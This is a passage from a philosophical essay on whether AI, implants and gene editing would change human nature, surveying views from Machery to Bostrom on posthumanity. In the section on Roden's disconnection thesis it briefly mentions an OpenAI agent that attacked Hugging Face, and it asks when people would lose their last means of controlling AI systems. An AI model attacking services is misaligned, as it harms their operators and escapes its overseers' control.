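| Machery | No change | No change, unless an evolved trait becomes rare | No change | Disputed |
| Ramsey | Change, if human lives go differently | Change | Slight change | Change |
| Foot and Nussbaum | No change | No change, though people may flourish more or less | No change | Change only if the standard shifts |
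| Hull | Nothing to change | Nothing to change | Nothing to change | Nothing to change |
| Lewens | Change, if people reliably behave differently | Change, if people reliably behave differently | Doubtful | Change |

On most of the accounts, the first case, which is the future Good described, would not change human nature. These accounts concern what people are like, and a machine can surpass people without altering them. Ramsey and Lewens leave room for a change because they count the effects of people's surroundings. If nobody trained for a profession any more because machines did the work better, many links between earlier and later parts of a life would disappear. Foot and Nussbaum would say that people might flourish less in such a world, particularly if machines made their decisions for them, but that the standard for flourishing would stay the same.

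The definitions disagree about whether traits learned from AI assistants would count as part of human nature. Machery would exclude whatever children learned from an assistant, as he excludes the belief that water is wet. Ramsey and Lewens would include it if it became common, like any other trait. Under Heyes's definition, an assistant might change human nature if it gave most children a new mechanism for thinking, but would not if it only gave them answers.

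Even on Machery's account, an assistant could remove something from human nature. The capacity to speak is part of human nature, but a child who never hears language does not develop it. If most children spent so much time with machines that some evolved social ability no longer developed, that ability would stop being part of human nature. For the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, whose view is close to Foot's, flourishing means learning to reason independently about what to do, which people manage only with help from others. A child would fall short of this if an assistant made the learning unnecessary, but not if it helped the child learn.

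The 1% with implants are far too few to count as a change in human nature under Machery's definition. Even if everyone had implants, the new ability would not count, because surgeons would have produced it, not evolution. Kurzweil's merger could therefore multiply everyone's intelligence a millionfold and change human nature only if it also removed an evolved trait. This strange result suggests that Machery's definition, which he designed to study evolved behaviour, does not capture what Kurzweil is predicting.

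Ramsey's account handles the implants more naturally, as a new link that is robust but rare. Lewens's account leaves the case unclear, because a disposition of the whole species might or might not include what a small minority can do. In *Matteo Mameli's Why Human Nature Matters and Marco J Nathan's The Quest*, a review of two books, Lewens (2024) asks what would be wrong with simply describing what most humans are like most of the time. The implants would not count as a change in human nature on that description.

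The accounts disagree most about gene editing. If human nature is an essence, it cannot change, so either edited children have it and human nature is the same, or they lack it and are not human. On Machery's account, human nature would not change at first, because most people alive would be unedited. Half the world's population is under about 31, so if every newborn were edited, edited people would become the majority after roughly three decades, or somewhat later as the population ages.

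Even if gene editing gave most people better memories, it would be unclear whether they owed them to evolution. Machery allows any evolutionary process, including chance, to produce part of human nature, and a memory improved by editing is certainly a modification of an older trait. But if the improvement became common because parents or governments chose it, its spread would look more like the spread of schooling. The case for counting it as part of human nature would be stronger once editing had stopped and children inherited the genes from their parents.

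Foot's defenders accept that a species' form of life can change through mutation and selection. They could say that an excellent memory eventually becomes part of the human form of life, and that someone with today's memory then has a defect. Nussbaum's standard would change only if people came to think a fully human life required such a memory.

### How often human nature has changed

If Lewens is right, human nature has changed many times already. In most mammals and most people, the ability to digest the sugar in milk fades after infancy. Within the last 10,000 years or so, genes that preserve this ability spread among herding peoples, and about a third of the world's adults can now digest it. A large majority of adults can now read, up from a small minority two centuries ago.

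Machery's stricter account has the same consequence, though for fewer traits. He thinks dark skin was part of human nature until skin colours diversified, possibly about 7,000 years ago. Larger changes may have happened before that. People with modern anatomy appeared roughly 150,000 years ago, but symbols, complex tools and coordinated hunting may not have been widespread until about 50,000 years ago. So for most of the species' history, the majority of humans may have lacked some of the mental traits that now seem most typical of them.

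Kurzweil's fourth premise is therefore easy to satisfy on the permissive accounts, but it then means much less than he suggests. On those accounts, a merger with machines would change human nature, but so did milk and the alphabet. His definition of humans as the species that expands how it thinks seems to describe an essence, and Hull's objection applies to it, because newborns don't try to exceed the limits of the species and many adults are content with them. The definition is more plausible as a claim about what people tend to do, but then a merger would result from human nature, and it could still change it.

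So a change in human nature would not be new or alarming in itself, but that doesn't make every such change safe. The genes that let adults digest milk spread family by family over thousands of years, whereas a programme to edit every newborn would alter a whole generation before anyone knew how the first edited children had turned out as adults.

The philosopher Marco Nathan argues that nobody can sensibly fear or welcome the enhancement of human nature without first deciding what human nature is. Lewens, reviewing Nathan's book, replies that people can ask about particular traits instead. They can debate the risks of altering attention span or empathy, in a few people or in many, through gene editing by a national health service or through more instructive children's television. Lewens's approach is also better for thinking about the Singularity. Whether human nature will change depends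 mostly on the definition, so it is more useful to ask something that evidence could help to answer, such as whether people will still be able to make their own decisions.

### Fukuyama's Factor X

Many critics of enhancement think that changing human nature would be wrong, or at least very dangerous, however often it has happened before. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that equal rights depend on something all humans share, which he called "Factor X". Factor X is a combination of qualities such as reason, language and emotion, not any one of them. Fukuyama describes it as "all these qualities coming together in a human whole", in a passage quoted by Hughes (2007) in *Beyond Human Nature*. Altering one quality might therefore damage the whole, and with it the reason for treating everyone as equals.

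Hughes, who campaigns for enhancement, finds this conveniently vague. If human nature were a list of qualities, people could improve them one at a time, but nobody can check whether an indefinable whole has survived. He also accuses Fukuyama of refusing to define human nature. That is unfair. Fukuyama leaves Factor X undefined, but elsewhere in the book he defines human nature as the behaviour and characteristics typical of the species that come from genes rather than the environment, a definition close to Machery's.

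Hughes's better argument starts from a point Fukuyama accepts, that people already differ greatly in height and intelligence without losing their equal rights. If everyone became more intelligent together, the differences between them could stay the same. Hughes concedes that equality would be harder to maintain if a minority suddenly became superintelligent. Fukuyama's worry therefore applies much more to the 1% with implants than to universal gene editing, although most of the accounts in the table find less change in human nature in the implant case. The danger comes from the gap between people, and it would be just as serious if human nature did not exist.

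Hull had already asked why people must all be essentially the same to have rights. A society can give equal rights to people who differ in every measurable way, as long as its members agree to. Fukuyama could answer that they might stop agreeing if the differences became large enough. That is a reasonable prediction about politics, but it doesn't depend on Factor X.

### Habermas and Sandel

In *The Future of Human Nature*, which appeared in English in 2003, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that people need to see their lives as their own to shape, and that parents who design their children could undermine this. A teenager made to practise the violin can argue, rebel and eventually give it up, but she cannot undo her parents' choice of a gene meant to make her musical. Habermas thought this would also make parents and children unequal, because the child can never design the parents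 in return. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can assume that the child would have agreed.

Nobody can argue with unedited genes either. Habermas answers that no other person intended them, so they do not make the child part of someone else's plan. This difference matters more for some edits than others. A gene for musical talent might push a child towards her parents' favourite career, whereas a better memory would be useful in almost any life she chose. Some effects of ordinary upbringing, such as a person's first language, are also hard to undo.

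Habermas's argument doesn't apply to adults who choose implants for themselves. It applies in part to children's AI assistants, especially if a few companies decide how every assistant talks and what it encourages. A child could later reject that influence only if the assistant had left her able to question it.

The American philosopher Michael Sandel objected to the attitude behind enhancement. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), he argued that people should regard their talents and their children as gifts they did not wholly earn or choose, and that parents who design a child are trying to control what they should welcome as it comes. He also feared that enhancement would weaken solidarity, because successful people have a reason to share with others when they recognise that their abilities were partly luck. If abilities could be chosen, success would look entirely deserved, and people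 would blame failure on parents who hadn't bought the right genes.

Sandel does not object to medicine, which he sees as restoring natural abilities, but the line between medicine and enhancement is hard to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the example of vaccines, which prevent disease by making the body more resistant than it would normally be. Few people think parents who vaccinate a child are failing to accept her. Parents might also edit a child's genes out of concern for her rather than a wish for control. Sandel's point about solidarity is stronger, though a child whose parents could afford good genes would still have been lucky, and society could remind her of it.

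### Buchanan's replies

The philosopher Allen Buchanan answered such critics in a 2009 article and in his book *Beyond Humanity?* (2011). His first reply is that human nature contains bad traits as well as good ones. Machery gives bias against outsiders as an example of a trait that might be part of human nature. Even if this bias is natural, that is no reason to keep it.

Buchanan's second reply is that removing a bad trait need not destroy the good ones, because evolution tends to build organisms from partly independent parts. If every part depended on every other, almost any mutation would be disastrous and species could hardly evolve at all. This defeats the general argument suggested by Fukuyama's human whole, that everything valuable in people is so closely connected that changing any part threatens the rest. It does not show that any particular edit is safe, because many genes influence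 several traits. Researchers would still have to find out what else an edit for memory affected.

Some critics also worry that people who altered their nature would lose their means of judging what is good. Buchanan answered that people already call parts of human nature bad, so they must be judging it by some standard other than human nature itself.

*Is There a Role for 'Human Nature' in Debates About Human Enhancement?* disputes the first of these replies. Foot and Thompson regard bias and cruelty as defects, and therefore not as part of human nature, however common they are. That makes human nature good by definition, so Buchanan's critics cannot appeal to it to decide which traits are defects. The article lends modest support to enhancement, because an intervention that cured a widespread defect would bring people closer to the human standard.

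### Where to draw a limit

Rejecting these arguments would not mean accepting every possible change, but critics have found it hard to say where to stop. The philosopher Hans Jonas suggested using fear as a guide. By this test, an artificial heart is acceptable because it frightens few people, but a brain linked wirelessly to other brains or to AI is not. The bioethicist Leon Kass similarly relied on repugnance. Nussbaum objects that people often feel disgust toward those who are merely different, and Goldin (2026) points out in *Human Nature and the Transhuman* that many people once felt it about interracial marriage.

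Goldin calls himself a kind of "bioconservative", someone who opposes radical changes to human biology, but he prefers to base the limits on Nussbaum's list of abilities. He therefore accepts artificial limbs, and brain–computer interfaces for people who can no longer speak. He rejects a hive mind, in which many people would think as one, because its members could no longer imagine things for themselves or plan their own lives. By the same reasoning, a memory implant would be acceptable if its owner remained in control of her thoughts. Kurzweil's merger could be acceptable or unacceptable, depending on whether the artificial neurons extended a person's own thinking or took it over.

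This is more useful than asking whether the merger would change human nature, but Goldin warns that the list depends on what people value, and their values might change as they added one small device after another. People who had grown used to sharing their thoughts might no longer consider independent thinking essential. Goldin writes "I am afraid that I have no answer" when asked what would prevent this.

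The philosopher Nicholas Agar counts an enhancement as too radical if it leads people to reject the way they previously valued their experiences. Goldin replies that religious conversion and growing up can do the same. Agar answers that growing up is different because children expect to lose interest in their toys and look forward to it. People considering a merger with machines could not know in advance whether they were in the same position as those children.

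## A new species or a successor

People who say that the Singularity will transform the human species could mean three things. Humanity could change as a whole, until nearly everyone differed from the people alive today. Part of humanity could split off while the rest stayed much the same. Or something else could replace humanity.

Kurzweil mostly describes the first outcome and Moravec the third. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) recounts that the British scientist J. D. Bernal predicted the second in 1929. Bernal expected a conflict between "humanizers" and "mechanizers" to end in "the splitting of the human", with one group perfecting ordinary human life and the other "groping unsteadily beyond it". Only the first outcome fully delivers what Kurzweil promises, because a split might leave most people unchanged and a replacement would not transform anyone.

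### What makes a new species

Biologists define species in several ways. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, lists three features that the definitions generally share: common ancestry, similar genomes and the ability to interbreed. The best-known definition, the biological species concept, treats a species as a group of populations whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. By this test, posthumans would become a separate species when they could no longer have viable children with humans.

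Greater ability does not by itself create a new species. This remains true if people are human because of their descent, as Powell, Kahane and Savulescu (2012) also hold in *Evolution, Genetic Engineering, and Human Enhancement*. Suppose an implant gives a woman a thousand times the memory of anyone else, and she has children with a man who has no implant. The children start life with ordinary brains, so her implant has not changed the species.

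Agar thinks there is a good chance that radical enhancement would create reproductive barriers. Blackford replies that the barriers Agar describes are mainly psychological, and perhaps no greater than those that already exist between people of different cultures or classes. People who never aged might mostly marry each other, as rich people in Hollywood do, but some would still have children with outsiders. A rule of thumb in population genetics is that about one newcomer per generation is enough to stop two populations drifting far apart by chance.

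Deliberate editing could overcome this, because parents could edit each child again. Engineers might also make genetic changes so large that edited and unedited people could not have fertile children together. But a new human species is unlikely to appear soon unless somebody sets out to create one.

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher Roden (2013) doubts that the biological species concept would be much use in a posthuman world. Laboratories could move genes between groups that cannot interbreed, while uploads and AI systems do not reproduce sexually.

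### How fast a change could spread

Inherited genetic changes affect human evolution only if many people have them. About 130 million babies are born each year, and the world has about 8.2 billion people. If 1% of newborns had edited genes, there would be 26 million edited people after 20 years, or 0.3% of humanity, and the oldest would be 20.

If edited people had no more children than anyone else, inheritance would keep the edited version of a gene about as common as it was, and its share would grow mainly through new edits. Editing 1% of births would therefore raise that share by roughly one percentage point per generation. After ten generations, or nearly three centuries, about a tenth of all copies of the gene would be the edited version.

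Implants could spread faster because adults can have them, but giving them to 1% of humanity within 20 years would take about 11,000 operations a day. ChatGPT, which does not change the species biologically, gained 900 million weekly users in under four years, about 35 times as many people as the editing programme would reach.

### Roden's disconnection thesis

Roden's definition of the posthuman also covers machines. People depend on languages, laws, cities and machines, which in turn depend on people. He calls this system the "Wide Human". Anything that needs the system to function and also contributes to it is a "wide human", including mobile phones, domestic animals and toothbrushes.

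A descendant, in Roden's sense, is anything that part of this system produces through a technical process, and anything that descendant produces in turn. It may be biological, artificial or a mixture. It becomes posthuman when technical changes allow it to function and reproduce without the system. Its descendants are then posthuman too.

This definition does not require posthumans to be better or more intelligent than people, or to have lost some human essence. Roden imagines people who share their thoughts directly, in a form without sentences. They might gradually become unable to take part in human society, and unaltered people could not take part in theirs.

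In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. That capacity may be for staying healthy, for thinking or for emotion.

| Case | Member of *Homo sapiens*? | Descendant, for Roden? | Posthuman, for Roden? | Posthuman, for Bostrom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
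| Adult with a memory implant | Yes | Yes | Not while she depends on human society | Yes, if her memory is good enough |
| Uploaded mind on a company's servers | No | Yes | Not while people maintain the servers | Yes, if it thinks far better than people |
| AI with no biological human ancestor | No | Yes, if people or their machines built it | Not while people build and power its computers | Yes, if it is capable enough |

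An AI or an uploaded mind would become posthuman in Roden's sense if it could run its own power stations and chip factories and make more of its kind. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face was far from able to do this. An AI built by aliens could never be posthuman in this sense, however closely it resembled a human-built one, because it would not descend from anything human.

Roden's test is useful because observers could check whether something meets it. But independence is a poor guide to importance. A bacterium that escaped from a laboratory and thrived in the wild because of an engineered gene would seem to count as posthuman, but a superintelligent AI that governed the world would not, as long as it needed people to repair its power lines. Vinge's posthuman era could therefore begin without anything becoming posthuman in Roden's sense. The test is better at identifying when people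 would lose their last practical means of controlling what they had made.

### Mind children

Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children". The name fits a language model better than it fits most machines, because the model learns from the writing of a vast number of people and acquires their languages, much of their knowledge and some of their prejudices. AlphaZero, by contrast, was given little more than the rules of chess and learned the game by playing against itself.

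Roden's definition cannot capture this difference, because it counts both systems, and even toasters, as descendants of humanity. Learning from people also does not make a system their biological descendant, just as a novelist who learns to write by reading Jane Austen does not become hers. If everyone died and language models kept running, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, even if the models continued to write in English.

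Moravec could answer that culture matters more than genes, and that a civilisation of machines could carry on what people value most. People would then have a reason to care what the machines were like, and might be less sad about being replaced, as parents may be less sad about dying because their children will live on. But humans would still be replaced. A parent's hopes for a child also depend partly on knowing what human children are like, and people know much less about what machines would do with the culture they inherited.

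### Machine time and human time

*Should we rage rage against dying mites*, an essay from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, points out that even cautious forecasters expect machines to overtake people within centuries. That is almost no time compared with how long natural selection took to produce humanity. Human enhancement does not depend on natural selection either, but some of its steps are still slow. The table shows how many complete rounds of improvement would fit between the end of 2026 and the end of 2045, using rough figures for the length of each round.

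| Process | Time for one round | Complete rounds by the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a new AI model | 6 months | 38 |
| Testing a new drug in people | 8 years | 2 |
| Editing an embryo and testing the adult | 19 years | 1 |
| One human generation | 28 years | 0 |

Six months between models is a cautious estimate for AI, given how quickly Anthropic released models in early 2026. If each model were 5% better than the last on some scale, the model after 38 rounds of improvement would be more than six times as good as the first. Two rounds of drug development would need gains of about 150% each to match that.

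AI could also speed up biology. It might predict which genes affect memory, design a drug in an afternoon or rule out thousands of bad candidates before anyone tests them. If designing a drug now takes four years and testing it in people takes eight, instant design would cut the total from twelve years to eight, making progress only one and a half times as fast. To do much better, AI would have to shorten the tests.

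Testing may be easier for cognitive enhancement than for life extension, because researchers can see within hours whether a drug helps people solve puzzles. An accurate computer model of the body might replace some trials, but regulators would first need evidence that the model was right, and some harms take years to appear. Gene therapies for adults would avoid the wait for a new generation, but they would still need testing.

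Kurzweil's better reply is that people who merge with machines don't have to race them. Once an implant connected someone's brain to the cloud, that person could benefit from each new model without another operation, just as someone with an old phone can use a new chatbot. Building and testing the connection would be the slow part, but it would have to happen only once. Most later gains would come from the machine. If Hutter is right that the biological part would eventually become superfluous, the result might look more like a replacement than a transformation.

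Machines will probably improve faster than people can through biological enhancement alone, unless people deliberately slow the development of machines. That makes a change in the whole species by 2045 very unlikely, but it does not mean machines will replace people. Chimpanzees did not die out when a more intelligent ape appeared, although their survival now depends largely on what people do.

### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

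Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people alive today could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. He accepts that other posthuman lives would be terrible, as some human lives are. He leaves aside whether anyone could create posthumans, what it would cost and how it would affect society.

He starts with things people already want. They pay for health care, and many value good memories and lively minds. In one survey he cites, only 27% said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64% said living that long would be worth it even if they had to watch their diet, exercise, and avoid smoking, alcohol and stress. These answers are hard to reconcile, which suggests that people's first replies about how long they want to live are not very reliable.

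Bostrom also tells a story about a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the mountain and sees plains, forests, lakes and the sea stretching to the horizon. Even before exploring this land, the tribe could reasonably expect it to hold valuable resources. In the same way, posthumans would have a far larger range of possible lives than people do, so it would be surprising if all the best lives were ones that people can live.

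This is a good argument that excellent posthuman lives are possible, but a weaker reason for trying to live one, because a wider range of possible lives also includes more bad ones. A scout sent into new territory can come home if the land is bad, but someone who had redesigned her own mind might not be able to change back, or might no longer want to.

### Agar's case against it

Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps people within or close to the present human range, but opposes radical enhancement, which takes important abilities far beyond it. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he defends "species-relativism", the view that members of one species may rightly value experiences that have no value for members of another. He therefore thinks people should judge enhancement by human values, and that by those values they would lose more from radical enhancement than its supporters realise. In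 *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, he gives the examples of Jane Austen's novels, which people care about because of what they reveal about human beings, and the distinctively human ways in which people relate to those closest to them.

Posthumans might not lose all of this, just as adults can still enjoy children's books, although few would want to read nothing else. Blackford objects more fundamentally that if people have always chafed at their limits, wanting to exceed them may itself be a human value, and human values need not include staying human. Falao (2016) similarly argues in *From Humanity to Posthumanity* that being human does not oblige anyone to remain so.

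Agar has since partly changed his mind. In *How going to space changes the debate about radical human enhancement* (2025), he still allows that radical enhancement may be unwise and wrong for people on Earth, but considers it essential for people who settle in space. This is a large concession, because if the same change could be right in space and wrong on Earth, it cannot be wrong just because it takes people beyond the human range.

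### Judging a change that changes the judge

Blackford thinks that Agar's strongest argument is about what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences and has little to do with species. Such experiences teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change the values by which they judge the result.

Bostrom describes someone in the early stages of enhancement who stops spending weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends. The person finds new friends, plays the saxophone in a jazz band and campaigns for political prisoners. Bostrom says this life is better "by any reasonable criteria". But before the change, the same person might have considered losing those old friends a disaster. Afterwards the person is delighted, but the enhancement produced that delight, so the delight can't settle which judgment was right.

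People face milder versions of this problem when they have children or train as doctors. Blackford observes that they manage because they are open to changing and can watch others who have gone before them. The first radically enhanced people would have nobody to watch, so he recommends moderate enhancement first, with pauses to take stock. This is sensible but does not remove the difficulty, because at each pause people would judge the next step by values that the previous step had already changed. They could still end up in a state they would have rejected at the start.

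In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari argues that posthumanity should carry no weight in decisions about enhancement. Countless parents with different values would choose different traits for their children, so nobody can say what posthumans would be like, and something unknown cannot be a reason. Greater abilities also do not guarantee better lives. Vaccari borrows the example of Cynthia, who could have used her exceptional empathy to be a kind social worker but instead uses it to sell nonexistent property to vulnerable retired people.

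Vaccari applies the same reasoning to opponents who warn of an appalling posthuman future, since they don't know what it would be like either. He is right that calling a life posthuman doesn't establish whether it is good. But he goes too far in dismissing the unknown, because a healthy person has good reason to refuse a pill with completely unknown effects when she knows what she could lose. People can also judge some features of a posthuman future now, such as whether it would contain less pain or whether anyone would survive.

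Roden draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance. He thinks people have a duty to evaluate what their technology may produce, and they can't evaluate posthumans before any exist, so they have an interest in creating posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves. He answers appeals to caution by pointing out that a rule against every uncertain technology would forbid almost everything. But people can reject that rule and still be especially careful about steps they can't undo. By Roden's own definition, posthumans would no longer need human society, so finding out what they are like is a poor reason to create them.

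The problem of changing standards depends on the outcome. If machines replaced humanity, no people would be left to judge the result. Rueda considers whether a duty to create the best possible lives could require humanity to cause its own extinction in favour of better successors, but concludes that a full programme of posthuman evolution would be ethically flawed. If everyone changed together, they might all approve, and nobody with the old values would remain to disagree.

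If humanity split into humans and posthumans, the people who remained unaltered could compare the two ways of life and decide whether to follow. But Blackford warns that if the two groups no longer felt spontaneous empathy for each other, cooperation between them could break down, leading to civil strife.
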